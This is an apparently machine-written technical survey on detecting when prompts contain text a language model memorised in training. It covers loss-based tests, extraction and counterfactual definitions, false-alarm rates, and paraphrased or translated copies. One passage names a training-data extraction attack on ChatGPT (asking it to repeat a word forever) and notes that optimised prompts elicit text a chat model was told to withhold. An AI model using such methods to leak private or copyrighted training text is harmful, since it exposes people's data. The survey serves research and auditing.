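# Detecting memorised training content in prompts to language models

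## Background: how training text is remembered and returns in prompts

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train one by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until it is good at predicting the text in a very large collection of documents. Most of what the parameters store is general, such as grammar and widely repeated facts, but some of it is the wording of particular documents. Memorised content is text that a model can recall because it was in the training data, rather than because it is easy to predict. Users often paste such text into prompts, for example a published test question, a famous puzzle or a page of a novel. The model may then answer from memory, which can inflate a test score or produce the old answer to a question that someone has changed. A detector of memorised content would find these passages in the prompt.

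### Next-token training and loss

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training runs through real documents, compares these probabilities with the token that actually followed, and changes the parameters slightly so that this token would have had a higher probability. The quantity that training lowers is the loss: the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, write it as

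$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the model's probability and $x_{<t}$ stands for everything before token $t$. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, a probability of one half gives 0.69, and one in a thousand gives 6.9. Low loss means little surprise.

A model can have low loss on a text, meaning that it predicts the text well, either because it has memorised the text or because the text is easy to predict. A model that has memorised the Gettysburg Address gives "forth" a high probability after "our fathers brought", although the word would otherwise be hard to guess. A model also gives 14 a high probability after "2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12", whether or not that list was in its training data. Slonski (2024), in *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, identifies confusion between these two causes as the main weakness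 of detectors that rely on loss.

### Why some texts stick

The standard measurements come from Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), who tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on a public collection called the Pile, in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They gave each model the opening of a training sequence and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly when it always chose its most probable token. The success rate rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies of a sequence in the training data, over a range from 2 copies to about 900. It also rose by 19 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Longer openings raised it too, and the largest model completed 33% of the sequences when given 50 tokens and 65% when given 450.

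These percentages don't represent the training data as a whole, because Carlini and colleagues deliberately over-sampled repeated text. They estimate that the 6-billion-parameter model memorised at least 1% of its whole training set. To check that the successes were not just good guesses, they also tested GPT-2, a similar model with different training data, on the same sequences. It completed about 6% of them, against 40% for the GPT-Neo model of its size, and its successes were mostly number sequences, repetitions and stock phrases. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) still treats repetition, model size and context as the established causes of memorisation.

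Text that occurs hundreds of times on the web differs in kind from text that occurs once, so counting natural duplicates cannot quite isolate the effect of repetition. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by inserting book passages, invented biographies and test questions into training data at random, each between 0 and 256 times. It trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The larger model showed memorisation after fewer copies. The same number of copies led to weaker memorisation when the training set was larger, so the effect of repetition depends on how often a text occurs relative to the rest of the data. The 1-billion-parameter model had forgotten the insertions by the end of training if they came only in the first quarter, but it recalled more if they came only in the last quarter than if they were spread throughout.

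*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) compares models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and reports that the share of rare text in what they memorise grows with model size, from 4.49% to 11.34%. A detector's list of famous passages therefore covers a smaller share of what larger models memorise. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) finds that recall is strongest near the beginning of repeated excerpts, so a model that could recite a page from its first line may show no sign of remembering a quotation from the middle. A text can be labelled "memorised" only for a particular model.

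### Three stages at which a model can meet a text

*SoK* (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of memorisation, divides training into three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in web pages, books and other documents. In supervised fine-tuning, it trains on prompts paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a reward model or an automatic checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable.

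The training stages leave different traces. In Tao and colleagues' formulation of supervised fine-tuning, the loss covers only the response tokens, so training raises the probability of the answer and uses the question as context. Reinforcement learning does not directly raise the probability of any given text. If the checker evaluates only the final answer, the calculation does not use a published solution to the question.

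In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared how well loss detects training problems after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. They included 64 competition mathematics problems in the training data (members) and held out another 64 (non-members). They measured how well loss separated the two groups by AUROC, the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC was 0.49 before training, 0.66 after one pass of supervised fine-tuning and 0.91 after a second. After reinforcement learning with matched exposure to the same problems, it was still 0.49, although the training had changed the model's accuracy, which rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on members and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on non-members. With so few problems, the size of that gap is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 16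 points), but loss clearly failed to separate members from non-members after reinforcement learning.

Models may still memorise some of their reinforcement learning data. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted a model trained with reinforcement learning with only the opening of its chat format. Some of the questions it produced matched its reinforcement learning data word for word. The probability of some training questions rose from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$ during reinforcement learning. Only training questions were measured, so part of the rise may reflect a general shift towards questions of that style. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, cite a 2024 study by Pappu and colleagues in which code models memorised little of their reinforcement learning data, though they mostly retained text memorised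 in fine-tuning. According to *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026), later training on unrelated facts made it easier to extract personal data that the model had already memorised.

### The detection problem

A detector receives a prompt of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and has some access to a model. It should return a score for each token, high where the model can recall the surrounding text and low elsewhere. Each token needs its own score because people mix pasted text with their own words. Slonski gives an example in which a single input contains excerpts from several speeches in a row. His detector colours each token, and the memorised speeches, including Lincoln's, stand out from neighbouring ones in much the same style. *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025) also aims to show which tokens within a sequence a model has memorised.

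Most work on memorisation checks whether a model's output copies known text. This is a poor way to detect memorised text in a prompt, because the model may simply be copying the passage from the prompt. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, told a model to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from outside it, and it succeeded equally often on both. The check can also miss memorised text, since the answer to a memorised exam question may be a single letter, which is too short to match to a source.

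Output checks also miss memorised text that the model does not reproduce. Hartmann and colleagues point out that a filter on outputs stops the text from appearing but leaves the memory in the parameters. In *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025), Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues tested a hundred *New York Times* articles that the newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI listed as memorised by GPT-4. By May 2024 the model no longer reproduced them exactly. When the researchers hid surprising words and asked GPT-4 to restore them, they could still flag 44% of the articles, though about a third of all their alarms were false. Small changes of wording can also hide memory, and Barbero and colleagues estimate that string matching undercounts what they extracted at least tenfold. Some memorised text almost never appears in outputs.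 For Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper and colleagues found evidence of memory for 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear verbatim within 100,000 attempts.

Short matches, by contrast, overstate memorisation. Cooper and colleagues gave another model passages from Wikipedia and found that it reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of training passages. For passages written after its training ended, which it could not have memorised, the rate was 1.84%. About a quarter of the apparent recall was therefore due to the text being predictable.

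### What a detector would be for

The most obvious use of detecting memorised content is to correct test scores. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, a single copy of a test question in the training data was enough to raise accuracy on three of the benchmarks, but accuracy did not reliably improve on questions left out of training. An evaluator who knew which questions a model recalled could report its score on the rest.

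A detector could also warn a user that the model's answer may be for an older version of the question. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, contains pairs of nearly identical sentences with opposite answers. Wei and colleagues found that models trained on one sentence of a pair did worse on the other than on new sentences. Memorising a question can therefore make a model more likely to answer a slightly edited version incorrectly.

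The third use is finding private or copyrighted text. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) compares the medical model Me-LLaMA with the general model Llama 2 on a collection of hospital records. Counting exact matches of 30 tokens, it reports a memorisation rate of 15.32% for Me-LLaMA and 0.10% for Llama 2. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) finds that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 3.1 models appear to memorise most of several books and all of a few. They appear to memorise far less of most other books in the study, so an author or a court needs a result for the particular work.

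### Error rates and the rarity of memorised prompts

A detector scores each text and flags those above a threshold chosen by its user. The true positive rate is the share of memorised texts it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other texts it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, which makes it useful for comparing methods, but it does not measure how many memorised texts a detector catches when false positives must be very rare.

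AUROC also depends on which texts the experimenter chose, and a test set full of heavily repeated text makes any detector look good. Wei and colleagues used loss to pick out inserted questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In their largest model, AUROC was 0.53 for questions inserted once, 0.63 for four copies, 0.86 for sixteen and 1.0 for sixty-four.

How far to trust an alarm depends on how common memorised content is. Suppose that 1% of prompts contain some, and that a detector catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Among 10,000 prompts, 100 contain memorised content and 90 of them trigger an alarm. Of the other 9,900, 495 do so as well. Only 90 of the 585 alarms are right, or about 15%. In general, with base rate $\pi$, true positive rate $TPR$ and false positive rate $FPR$, the share of correct alarms is

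$$\frac{\pi \cdot TPR}{\pi \cdot TPR + (1-\pi)\cdot FPR}.$$

The false positive rate in this example would have to fall to about 0.9% for half of the alarms to be correct, and to about 0.1% for nine in ten to be correct. On a benchmark where half of the questions are memorised, about 95% of the original detector's alarms would be correct.

Published results also need adjusting for how rare memorised passages are in real prompts. Ravichander and colleagues tested their hidden-word method with GPT-4 on book passages, about half of them from well-known books. It flagged 63.9% of the passages from well-known books, and 82.6% of its flags were correct, which implies a false positive rate of roughly 13%. At those rates, if only one prompt in a hundred held a memorised passage, fewer than 5% of flags would be correct. Longer prompts are more likely to be wrongly flagged because each passage is another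 chance for a false positive. With a 5% false positive rate per passage and twenty independent passages, 64% of clean prompts would trigger at least one.

### What access a detector needs

Some detectors need only the model's outputs. The hidden-word method, for example, asks the model questions and reads the replies. Ravichander and colleagues describe output-only access as what most commercial models allow. Detectors that use loss need the probability the model gave to each token of the prompt, which a provider might not disclose.

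Slonski's detector uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a text. He trained a probe on activations from Pythia 1B, an open model. A probe is a small classifier that estimates one property of a text from the model's activations. Only someone who runs the model can obtain its activations, either the developer or, if the parameters are published, anyone with suitable hardware.

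Other methods search the training data. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) counts how often a token followed the same words in the pre-training data, and uses the counts to judge whether the model produced that token from memory. The method examines the model's written reasoning, but searching for prompt text would require the same data. A few open projects publish their training data, but for most commercial models only the developer has it, along with the activations and token probabilities.

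## Present, memorised, predictable and used: four different properties

The question of whether a model already knows a passage in a prompt can be about any of four properties. The passage is present if it was in the training data. It is memorised if the model can recall it because it was trained on it. It is predictable if a model could continue it correctly without having been trained on it. It is used if what the model learned from it changes the answer to the prompt.

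A text can have some of these properties without the others, as four examples show. The first is a software licence that thousands of web pages reproduce, the second is a blog post that occurs once in the training data, and the third is a number sequence, such as 1,014, 1,021, 1,028, that occurs nowhere in it. The fourth is a famous riddle with one detail changed. In the original, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon at the hospital says "I can't operate, he's my son". The surgeon is the boy's mother. In the changed version, the mother dies in the crash, so the surgeon can be the father.

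| Text in the prompt | Present | Memorised | Predictable | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence copied thousands of times | Yes | Almost certainly | Not to a model that has seen no copy | Depends on the question |
| Blog post seen once | Yes | Usually not | Only its stock phrases | Usually not |
| Number sequence never seen | No | No | Yes | No |
| Riddle with one detail changed | Only the original | Only the original | No | Often, if the model gives the old answer |

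A model may not use a text it has memorised. For example, a model that can recite the licence can count the paragraphs in a pasted copy without relying on memory. In the riddle, the prompt's wording is new, but the model may still answer from memory. Training can also affect answers in ways that are not detectable from the loss, as reinforcement learning did in the experiments by Dai and colleagues.

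### Presence depends on a matching rule

Memorisation requires that the text, or something close to it, was in the training data. Researchers choose how close a match must be to count. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) counts a text as a member of a dataset if it shares at least one run of $n$ consecutive tokens (an n-gram) with some document in it, a rule that covers most of those in the literature. The developers of Llama 3 looked for shared runs of 8 tokens, and those of GPT-4 for shared runs of 50 characters. With $n=8$, the changed riddle counts as present because most of its sentences match the original, but it counts as absent if $n$ is the length of the whole riddle.

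Liu and colleagues tested how much this choice matters. They trained a model of 1.6 billion parameters and collected about 150,000 sequences of 50 tokens that it completed word for word from the first half. They then removed these sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. When they deleted only exact copies, the new model still completed up to 40% of the sequences. The remaining data contained near-duplicates of every such sequence that they looked up. When they deleted every passage that shared even five consecutive tokens with a sequence, the new model still completed about 1%, mostly patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

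They also deliberately made models memorise a text that never appeared intact in the training data. They took a text too recent for the models to have seen, made as many as 2,000 copies, replaced about half of the tokens in each copy at random, and fine-tuned small models on the result. Even a model with half a billion parameters then completed the original word for word. A search for long shared runs would have classified the text as a non-member, although the training data contained the information.

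Most text that is present in the training data is not memorised, so the model cannot recite it. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) reports that the share of training sequences that fine-tuned models memorised ranged from 0.015% for a collection of web pages to 4.6% for emails from the company Enron.

### Definitions based on getting the text out

The oldest formal definitions treat a text as memorised if some prompt makes the model produce it. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, call a string $s$ of $N$ tokens extractable if there is a prefix $c$ such that

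$$s = \arg\max_{s' :\, |s'| = N} p_\theta(s' \mid c),$$

that is, if $s$ is the model's most probable continuation of $c$. In practice they replace the maximum with an ordinary way of generating text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, add two conditions: the string must come from the training data, and whoever builds the prompt must do so without access to that data.

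If a prompt can contain the target string, any string is extractable, because the prompt can be "Repeat the following sentence" followed by that string. The 2020 paper concedes this in a footnote. Banning exact repetition does not help, because a prompt can instead ask the model to put a sentence into lower case. The paper avoids the problem by using only short prefixes.

Discoverable memorisation is defined for a prompt fixed in advance, the prefix $p$ of a training text. The rest of the text, the suffix $s$, is discoverably memorised if the model produces exactly $s$ when given $p$. In their 2022 measurements, Carlini and colleagues give the example "My phone number is 555-6789". A model has memorised the number with four words of context if it continues "My phone number is" with exactly those digits.

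This test wrongly counts predictable text as memorised. If the number sequence had been in the training data, a model could pass by adding seven each time. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* classes such successes as reconstruction and finds that their number barely grows with model size, so even the smallest models in the study had learned the patterns. Someone who cannot search the training data also has to drop the condition that the text was in it, and the number sequence then passes even though the model never saw it.

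The test also misses memories. If the true suffix is the model's second choice at any point, the text fails, however probable it was. Xiong and colleagues describe a more tolerant version by Hayes and colleagues, called $(n,p)$-discoverable extraction, which asks whether the suffix appears at least once in $n$ random attempts with probability at least $p$. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, the condition is

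$$1-(1-q)^n \ge p.$$

A suffix that appears in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a hundred attempts. This version recovers some of the near misses, but it can still count predictable text as memorised.

Extractable and discoverable memorisation overlap only partly. Nasr and colleagues compared them on about 16,600 training sequences, using a 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model. The model completed 5,010 of the sequences from their true prefixes. When the researchers generated several hundred billion tokens from random prompts, the output contained only 1,799 of those 5,010, plus 618 sequences that the model had not completed from their prefixes.

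The term k-eidetic memorisation covers rarity. A string is k-eidetic memorised if it is extractable and occurs in at most $k$ documents of the training data $X$:

$$|\{x \in X : s \subseteq x\}| \le k.$$

Carlini and colleagues introduced $k$-eidetic memorisation in 2020 to separate the leak of one person's phone number from the recall of common phrases, and *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) still uses it, with test sequences that occur once in the training data. The definition excludes the licence for any small $k$, which suits a study of privacy but not a detector of everything a model can recall. It includes the blog post if the model can produce it. Read literally, it includes the number sequence on the same condition, because zero documents is within the limit. The limit applies to the number of documents that contain a string, not the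 number of times the string is used in training. A string can appear many times on one page, and GPT-2 was trained on its data about twelve times over, so text described as "seen once" in this literature may have been used in training a dozen times or more.

### Memorisation as compression

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues, in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, close the repetition loophole by limiting the length of the prompt. Their adversarial compression ratio for a text $y$ and a model $M$ is

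$$\mathrm{ACR}(M,y)=\frac{|y|}{|x^*|},\qquad x^*=\arg\min_x |x| \ \text{ such that } M(x)=y,$$

the length of the text divided by the length of the shortest prompt that yields it, both in tokens. A training text counts as memorised if the ratio is above 1. In their example, the 12 tokens of "To be or not to be, that is the question" come out of a model in response to a 4-token string of near-gibberish, which gives a ratio of 3. The reasoning is that a prompt shorter than the text could not have carried the text into the model, so the rest must have come from the parameters.

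An automatic search finds short prompts by swapping tokens until the model outputs the target, then trying again with fewer tokens. On Pythia 1.4B, almost half of a set of famous quotations had a ratio above 1, as did 8% of random Wikipedia sentences from the training data. No sentences from news articles written after training had a ratio above 1, nor did any strings of random tokens.

These controls do not include text that follows a rule. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the prompt "count from 1 to 1000" yields thousands of tokens, so the ratio is enormous. They exclude such cases because their concern is copyright in creative works, but a detector has to handle them because prompts often contain lists, tables and code. The method can also miss memorised text, because the search may not find the shortest prompt and a longer one gives too low a ratio.

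### Comparing models trained with and without the text

None of these definitions asks what the model would have done if the text had been missing from its training data. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, build their definition on that comparison. Let $A$ be a training procedure, $S$ a random subset of the data, and $M(A(S),x)$ the performance on text $x$ of the model trained on $S$. Then

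$$\mathrm{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{S\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{S\not\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big].$$

The first term is the average performance on $x$ of models trained with it. The second is the average for models trained without it, which in effect measures how predictable $x$ is. Performance is the share of tokens for which the model's first choice is correct. If models trained with a text get 90% of its tokens right and models trained without it get 30%, the score is 0.6. A number sequence in the training data would score close to zero, because both groups would continue it correctly.

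Zhang and colleagues estimated the scores for three collections of text. For each collection, they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. In the news collection, a press release in capital letters scored 0.65, a report on a dispute at a school scored 0.28, and articles that a financial website had produced from a template scored about 0.04. The hardest texts also scored low, because even the models trained on them did not learn them.

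The licence also scores close to zero, because when one copy is removed thousands remain, and the models trained "without" it have still seen the text. Among documents with near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between the number of near-duplicates and the score, whereas tests based on extracting the text find more memorisation as the number of copies grows. Zhang and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to isolate rare information. For a detector of memorised content, the low score is an error, because no model could guess the licence's wording without having seen it. Correcting the error would require removing all copies together, which again requires a matching rule to decide what counts as a copy.

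Training hundreds of versions of a large model would also be too expensive for most developers. The result would describe what models trained this way memorise on average, not what one released model has memorised.

The same comparison gives the clearest definition of use. Zhang and colleagues define the counterfactual influence of a training text $x$ on another text $x'$ as

$$\mathrm{infl}(x \Rightarrow x')=\mathbb{E}_{S\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{S\not\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x')\big].$$

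This definition differs from the previous one only in the text on which performance is measured. The original paper applied it to news articles, but $x'$ can also be a prompt, with $M$ measuring whether the answer is correct. If training on a test question raises accuracy on that question, the influence is positive. If training on a riddle makes models fail an altered version of it, the influence is negative. If a model recalls a question but would have solved it anyway, there is no influence, so a correct answer alone is not evidence that the model used its memory.

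Strongly memorised articles did not always have a strong influence in their data. A report on a recall of turkey meat had a memorisation score of 0.21 but raised the model's accuracy on another outlet's report of the same event by only 0.04. An article about a book by Pope Benedict had a lower memorisation score, 0.17, but raised accuracy on a nearly identical article elsewhere by 0.12.

Comparing existing models is a poor substitute for this experiment, because they differ in many other ways. When two models memorise to different degrees, it is hard to tell whether memorisation caused a difference in their results or only accompanied it. *Memory Dial* (2026) addresses this problem by training a family of models that share architecture, data and optimisation and differ only in how strongly training pushes them to memorise. This isolates the effect of memorisation on a whole test, but does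 not identify which memory led to a particular answer.

### Two recent corrections

Retraining is out of reach for large models, so researchers have looked for ways to correct the completion test using only the model at hand. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, start from the observation that a suffix can be probable after its prefix simply because it is probable everywhere. A model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because the name is a common placeholder. They therefore call a training sequence memorised only if

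$$P(s\mid p)>m \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{P(s\mid p)}{P(s)}>n.$$

Under the first condition, the model must be reasonably likely to produce the suffix $s$ after its true prefix $p$; the threshold $m$ is 0.01 for suffixes of four tokens. Under the second, the suffix must be much more likely after $p$ than after other prefixes. $P(s)$ is estimated by averaging the probability of the suffix over 5,000 prefixes drawn at random from the training data. The threshold $n$ is set separately for each model, using suffixes known to be easy.

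In the largest Llama and OPT models tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that met the first condition failed the second. The share was highest for short suffixes made up of names. Even in a test set where each sequence occurs only once in the training data, about 40% failed. In a check on 50 sequences with small models, the ratio correlated with counterfactual memorisation at 0.71.

A model could not have produced all the failing sequences without having seen them. For example, "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski" scores low because the name is common in the data and not tied to one sentence, but no model could guess it without having read about him. $P(s)$ also comes from a model that trained on the text, and Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that exposure can raise both probabilities and so compress the ratio. Number sequences cause the opposite error, because the measure filters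 out text that is common everywhere but not text that is easy to predict from its own prefix. The continuation "1,035, 1,042, 1,049" is very unlikely after a random prefix and nearly certain after the right one, so its ratio is huge and it counts as memorised if it occurs in the training data.

Dang and Mohaisen (2025), in *Memories Retrieved from Many Paths*, take a different approach and require that many prompts lead to the same text. They first compute a score $\eta$ from the model's confidence and accuracy in continuing the text, with extra weight on continuations from very short openings. A text $s$ is memorised if $\eta$ is above zero and a search finds at least

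$$P=\lceil \eta\,|s| \rceil$$

prefixes that differ in meaning and each make the model produce $s$ exactly. On a sample of web text, the required number averaged 2.6.

Under the completion test, the share of 95 famous quotations that Pythia models had memorised fell from 67% in the smallest model to 46% in the largest, which contradicts most other work, but under the multi-prefix definition it rose from 20% to 83%. The multi-prefix method is also strict about wording. Pythia 6.9B had memorised 84% of the quotations, but when the researchers changed at most two words in each, it had memorised only 3 of the 95 new versions. While searching for prompts that would produce the changed versions, they obtained the original for 94 of the 95. Similarly, the changed riddle in the prompt is not memorised, but a very similar text is.

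Part of the evidence for this definition is circular. Dang and Mohaisen report that their search succeeds far more often on memorised texts than on others, but they classify texts by whether the search succeeds. Their independent control was 1,000 strings of random tokens, and the search elicited none of them. Random strings are the easiest possible negatives. New but predictable text would be a harder test because a prompt can elicit it without the model having memorised it. For example, many different prompts can make a model count upwards.

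### Failure to recite a memorised text

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues measured how much memorised text a completion test can miss in ChatGPT. They had found that asking gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, to repeat one word forever could make it emit training text. They took the 1,000 longest memorised passages from this output and gave the same model all but the last 50 tokens of each to continue. It completed 3.5% exactly and came close in another 4%. Given the same openings, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model not trained for conversation, completed 75%.

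A completion test on ChatGPT alone would therefore have missed more than nine in ten of the passages the model was known to have memorised. This is probably because developers had trained it to reply to users, and sometimes to refuse requests, rather than to continue their text.

These models are old, but later work found similar gaps in others. Dang and Mohaisen tested chat models with and without the usual markers around the user's message. Llama 2 7B had memorised 89.5% of the famous quotations when tested without the markers and 20% with them; for Qwen3 14B the shares were 82.1% and 68.4%. Schwarzschild and colleagues showed that instructing a chat model to abstain from famous quotations stopped it from giving one, but an optimised prompt about as long as the one needed without the instruction still produced it. They also trained a model to forget invented facts about authors. After 16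 steps of this training, it completed none of the answers exactly, but short prompts still elicited a considerable share.

A model may recognise a passage that it does not recite. *DE-COP* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gave ChatGPT multiple-choice questions in which one option was a real passage from a book and three were paraphrases. ChatGPT picked the real passage nearly 80% of the time for *The Hobbit*. It did markedly worse on books published after its training, so differences between real prose and paraphrase do not fully explain the result. Recognition is closer to what a detector needs than recitation is, because the passage is already in the prompt.

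### What a detector has to report

A single label such as "known text" is too vague to act on. An author who asks whether a company trained on her book wants to know whether the text was present in the training data, and evidence of memorisation can help her only if the text was not predictable. Someone worried about the leak of a medical record wants to know whether the model memorised it, and a model that refuses to recite the record may still have done so. An evaluator who wants to correct a test score needs to know whether the model used what it memorised, because it would have answered some of the memorised questions correctly anyway.

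A detector therefore has to state which of the four properties it reports. If it reports presence, it should give the matching rule. If it reports memorisation, it should name the model and the test, and say how predictable text was excluded. If it reports use, it should compare the model's answer with the answer the model would have given without the memory. Calling the changed riddle "memorised" would be wrong, because the model has not memorised that wording, but calling it "not memorised" would hide the risk that the model answers from its memory of the original. The detector should instead tell the user that the model has memorised a riddle that differs from this one in a single detail.

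## Copies, paraphrases and altered versions: what must be recognised

A text that a model has memorised may appear in a prompt word for word, but people also retype it, reword it, translate it, quote part of it or deliberately change a detail. A detector has to recognise all of these forms, and the correct report differs for each.

A well-known puzzle illustrates the differences between copies, paraphrases and altered versions. A condemned man must choose one of three rooms. The first is on fire, the second holds armed assassins, and the third holds lions that have not eaten for three years. The third room is safest, because the lions have starved to death. The table assumes the model can recite this puzzle and its answer.

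| Form | The puzzle in this form | What stays the same | Correct report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The same text | Everything | The model has memorised this text |
| Near copy | "Cells" replaces "rooms" and a comma is missing | Almost all the words, in order | Memorised, apart from the changed words |
| Filled-in template | A sailor must choose between a flooded cabin, a cabin of pirates and a cabin of tigers that have not eaten for four years | The sentence frame and the trick | The frame is memorised and the details are new |
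| Paraphrase | Someone sentenced to die can pick an inferno, a firing squad or some big cats last fed three years ago | The meaning and the answer | The model knows this puzzle in other words |
| Translation | The third room holds "des lions qui n'ont pas mangé depuis trois ans" | The meaning and the answer | The model knows this puzzle in English |
| Fragment | The sentence about the lions, inside a long script for an escape-room game | The wording of one sentence | Only that sentence is memorised |
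| Altered variant | The first room is empty and the lions last ate three days ago | Most of the wording, but not the answer | The model knows a version in which these two details differ, and its answer may be wrong here |

### Exact and near copies

For an exact copy, a detector can look for a long run of words that the model predicts well even though they would be hard to guess without having seen the text. In a near copy, a few words that the model predicts poorly interrupt the run, such as "cells" where the model predicts "rooms". It is still correct to flag a near copy, and the matching rule that Cooper and colleagues use for membership allows for such small differences.

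The experiment by Liu and colleagues with randomly changed copies showed that models can also build up memory from near copies. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) wrote 100 artificial passages of 100 tokens, inserted ten versions of each in a book, and fine-tuned a model of 1.3 billion parameters on the books. They then used the ratio of the model's loss to another model's loss to distinguish these passages from 100 unseen ones. The AUROC was 0.90 when all ten versions were identical, 0.87 when nine of them each had 4 tokens replaced, and 0.68 when nine each had 32 replaced. A single copy gave 0.59, so even heavily changed versions strengthened the memory.

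Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, an announcement of the group's later work, reports that a near copy with 10% of its text changed has 60–80% of the effect of an exact copy on memorisation. Near copies are common in the Pile, where Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of repeated sequences had at least one with no more than 4 tokens replaced.

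Fragments of a text in the training data can also lead a model to reproduce it. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information (2025)* examines 177 email addresses that models began to reproduce after further fine-tuning, although the data held no exact duplicates of them. When the researchers removed text containing the names in those addresses and repeated that stage of training, the models no longer reproduced 167 of the 177.

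### Filled-in templates

Leases, product pages and automatically generated news reports fill a fixed template with new details. *Apertus (2025)*, the technical report on an open model, finds that the model's continuations overlap more with the training text when that text is repetitive, with distinct words making up at most 40% of the total word count. The report attributes much of this overlap to learning the template rather than memorising unique content.

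A detector could use the contrast between standard wording that the model predicts well and details that it predicts poorly. If the model has memorised the standard wording of a lease, flagging that wording is correct, but flagging the whole lease would wrongly suggest that the model has also memorised the tenant's name.

### Paraphrases and translations

A paraphrase keeps the meaning but changes the words, so the model may assign it as low a probability as new text. A detector therefore needs some other sign, such as the model's ability to produce the original wording or the answer.

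Rewordings of test questions are common in training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, by comparing numerical summaries of meaning, and had a language model judge the closest matches. They found equivalents of every task in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and of 76% of the competition problems in CodeForces. These equivalents include any training item that teaches the solution to the test item, not only paraphrases. No standard filter, including those that look for shared runs of words, removed more than 6.5% of these equivalents.

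Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewordings of half the questions in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on each half. On MBPP, it rose by 2 points on the questions whose rewordings were in the training data and by 7 on the others. When the model was trained on exact copies instead, the MBPP gains were 17 and 9 points. The model seems to have learned from the rewordings how to handle that type of question rather than the answers to particular ones. A reworded question in the training data therefore justifies a flag only if the model can also recall the question or its answer.

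Researchers often test for memorisation by rewording a question and checking whether accuracy falls. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans? (2026)* applies this test to 100 MMLU questions, and one of its versions replaces names with descriptions. *Same Question, Different Answers (2026)* argues that a fall in accuracy may reflect general sensitivity to wording, because rewording also turns some wrong answers into right ones. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners (2026)* combines rewording with small edits that change the question's meaning. A model that answers from memory should tend to keep its original answer after such an edit, while one that works out the solution should change it.

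Translating a text removes almost all the wording it shares with the original. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) translated three English multiple-choice tests into seven languages, trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the translations for 36 passes, and then tested them on the English originals. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU rose from 64% to 81% after training in Spanish, but only to 66% after training in Japanese. On MathQA, where most of the answer options are numerals that translation doesn't change, its score rose from 42% to more than 81% in every language. Results on the third test, ARC-Challenge, were mixed, and training in Chinese or Korean lowered Llama's score.

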